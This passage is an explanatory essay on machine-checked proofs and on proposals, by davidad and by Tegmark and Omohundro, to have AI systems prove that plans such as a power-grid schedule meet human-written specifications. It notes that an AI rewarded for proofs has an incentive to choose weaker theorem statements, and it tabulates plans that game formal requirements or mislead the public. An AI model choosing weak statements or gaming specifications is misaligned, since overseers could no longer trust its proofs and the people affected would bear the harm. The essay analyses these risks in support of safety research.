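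That is reasonable evidence for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence when the likely mistake is a statement that requires too little. An AI system that is rewarded for finding a proof also has an incentive to choose the weaker statement, if it can influence the wording.

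Mickus and Petkevičius audited a project whose contributors want to multiply large numbers faster than the best known methods. The contributors had divided the work into ten "missions", and the project's website marked five as proved. Three of the five established the full claim, and the other two covered only particular numerical cases. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none advanced the unsolved problem it was working on.

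AI systems can help compare a formal statement with the original, though not yet reliably enough to replace people. In one test that Mickus and Petkevičius cite, 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements but recognised only 52.4% of the correct ones. A model like that could approve about half of the correct statements and leave the rest for people to check.

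### Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

A reader can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) spending many hours as a student on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma. When he began to present the details, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and he "had nothing." He understood the lemma only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

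Machine checking widens this gap, because people can now be sure of a result before anyone has followed the argument. Xu Yue of *China Science Daily* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, called OpenAI's first version of the refutation completely unreadable. The researchers working with OpenAI produced a clearer version before publication and planned a fully readable one. Others posted simpler proofs within two days of the announcement. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and identifies the one estimate where most of the difficulty lies.

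A formal proof also does not guarantee that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean code. They found that the code often assumes more than the paper does, which makes one lemma weaker in Lean than in the paper. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the final theorem holds, provided its statement is right, but someone who reads the paper to learn why it holds may be studying a step that Lean never checked.

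To approve a plan, the grid judge may only need to know that it is safe, but the engineers who carry it out also need to know why it connects one district before another. If a transformer arrives six weeks late, the proof no longer applies, and engineers who don't know the reasons for the order cannot safely rearrange the work. They would have to wait for a new plan and a new proof.

### Proving that a plan meets a specification

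davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposes to treat plans in much the same way as theorems. People would settle two things: a world model, which is a formal account of how the world responds to actions, and a specification, which sets out what a plan must achieve and avoid. An AI system could then search for a plan as complicated as it liked. The work has five stages:

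1. AI systems draft the world model from scientific data and human ideas, and people review the changes much as programmers review code.
2. Other AI systems help people express their requirements in the model's language. Some of them look for futures that meet the current requirements but that people would strongly dislike.
3. An AI system searches for a plan, together with a proof that the plan meets the requirements with high probability.
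4. A program that has itself passed formal verification checks the proof.
5. The people affected read reports on the plan and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to go ahead.

davidad wrote this as an early draft and has since replaced most of it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI. The central idea is to avoid asking people whether a plan looks good. A plan cannot pass by being persuasive, so the search has less reason to produce persuasive plans.

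In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a similar proposal for software and the machines it controls. People would keep control of the specification, with AI help, and AI could write the code and its proof but not the proof checker. They argue that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but one verifier is only 300 lines long and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis case supports this. The fastest checker in Sutherland's tests checked the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, though it needed about 50 gigabytes of memory.

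Machine checking could help a lot with the grid plan. If the specification requires that supply meet demand in every hour without overloading any line, a proof would have to account for both the maintenance schedule and the load forecast. The January fault would then block the proof, even if nobody had thought to compare the two documents.

But the checker enforces only what people wrote down. Each requirement in this table sounds sensible, and a bad plan could meet it:

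| Formal requirement | A bad plan that meets it |
|---|---|
| The hospital's meter records no interruptions | Move the meter behind the diesel generator |
| The hospital loses power for at most nine hours a year | Let all nine hours come at once, after the generator's fuel runs out |
| No line ever carries more than its limit | Disconnect the hospital whenever demand is high |

These errors are all of the weak kind, which a proof does not expose. Kosoy's plain-language annotations, described earlier, could help a judge read such requirements, but the judge would still have to notice what is missing. Stage 2 of davidad's scheme helps more directly, because if an AI system presents the moved meter as a permitted future, people have a concrete reason to change the wording.

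One objection in davidad's own list of questions is that people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. davidad answers that good formal descriptions may be surprisingly compact, and that at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's several billion lines of code. The experiments described earlier support the objection. Programmers recognised only 49% of wrong one-line assertions, and judging a line in a specification is a similar task. If a specification had five wrong lines, one such reviewer would find all five less than 3% of the time. Three reviewers who made independent mistakes would together find all five about 49% of the time. Google can also repair its code after a failure, but the utility can carry out its plan only once.

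davidad lowers the demands on the specification by aiming for less than a full account of human values. It should limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, as laws do. That makes the specification shorter, but it leaves many disappointing plans acceptable.

### Harms that are hard to define

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised a harder case, in which powerful AI systems fill the world with arguments so persuasive that people lose the ability to reason well. To forbid this formally, the specification would have to distinguish arguments that mislead people from arguments that rightly change their minds. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could do so without first specifying human values or settling how people should reason about philosophical questions.

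davidad replied that the AI system which finds the plan would never argue about values with anyone. It could submit only a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification under the world model. People would debate values earlier, while drafting the specification, with AI assistants no more intelligent than they are. This protects the judge from persuasion during the review.

This safeguard does not by itself stop an approved plan from misleading people afterwards. The grid plan might meet its targets by sending households false but convincing messages about shortages. davidad proposes two further safeguards. The plan loses points for changing the world more than necessary, compared with a future in which no powerful AI acts. The world model also treats human behaviour as highly uncertain, so a plan that depends on steering people is hard to prove successful. Someone could still misuse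 the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

Another question in the discussion was how to measure that change, since any useful plan indirectly alters many things. A new power line affects where people live, what they read and whom they meet. davidad's outline gives no measure that would allow those effects but forbid propaganda. A cruder rule, such as forbidding the plan to send any message to the public, is easy to state formally but would also forbid honest warnings about planned power cuts.

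### When the world model is too large to review

A proof about a plan is only as reliable as the world model it uses, and that model is another description that people must judge. For the grid plan, the model would have to cover power lines, relays, weather, demand, repair crews and deliveries. If it were a tenth as long as the plan, reading it once would take 69 hours.

The model does have one advantage over the plan, which is that people can reuse it. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was useful because experts had examined it separately from the 17-million-line proof. Engineers could spend years reviewing a model of the grid and then use it to judge many plans. If they finished before the search for plans began, no AI system could shape the model to suit its proposal.

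Formalising the model would also mean writing down things that engineers take for granted. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof step so obvious that he had not mentioned it when explaining the proof in a 2025 post. Expressing it in Lean turned out to be very complicated. AI systems can do much of that work, but then people have to check what the AI wrote.

davidad expects the data to contain more than people can understand, and would discard whatever they cannot. To allow for the resulting ignorance, the world model is a set 𝓜 of possible models instead of a single one. A plan passes only if, for every model *M* in the set,

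P_*M*(the plan meets the specification) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable chance of failure. Suppose three models of winter demand give a plan a 99.9%, 99.5% and 92% chance of meeting the specification. If ε is 1%, the plan fails because of the third model. A larger set gives more protection against surprises, but fewer plans pass.

Simplifying the model has a similar drawback. A grid with 1,000 lines, each in or out of service, has 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301, far too many to examine one by one. Grouping the lines into 20 regions of 50 reduces this to about a million. To avoid underestimating failures, the simplified model could count a region as failed whenever any of its lines is out. If each line is out 1% of the time, independently of the others, a region would count as failed 39% of the time. Any proof based on this model would still be valid, but hardly any useful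 plan would have one. davidad hopes that AI systems will find better simplifications, and argues that if they cannot, the result will be a plan that is never approved rather than a disaster.

That reassurance applies to models that are too cautious, but not to a set of models that all leave out the same thing. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a computer system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, because it has only finitely many states. Their argument concerns a formal description of the system, and they list measuring the gap between such descriptions and physical equipment as an unsolved problem. If no model in the set includes the surge between the new solar equipment and the old relays, the proof will still pass every checker. Engineers can compare the model with records from the existing grid, but the surge won't appear in those records because the equipment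 that causes it hasn't been installed yet.
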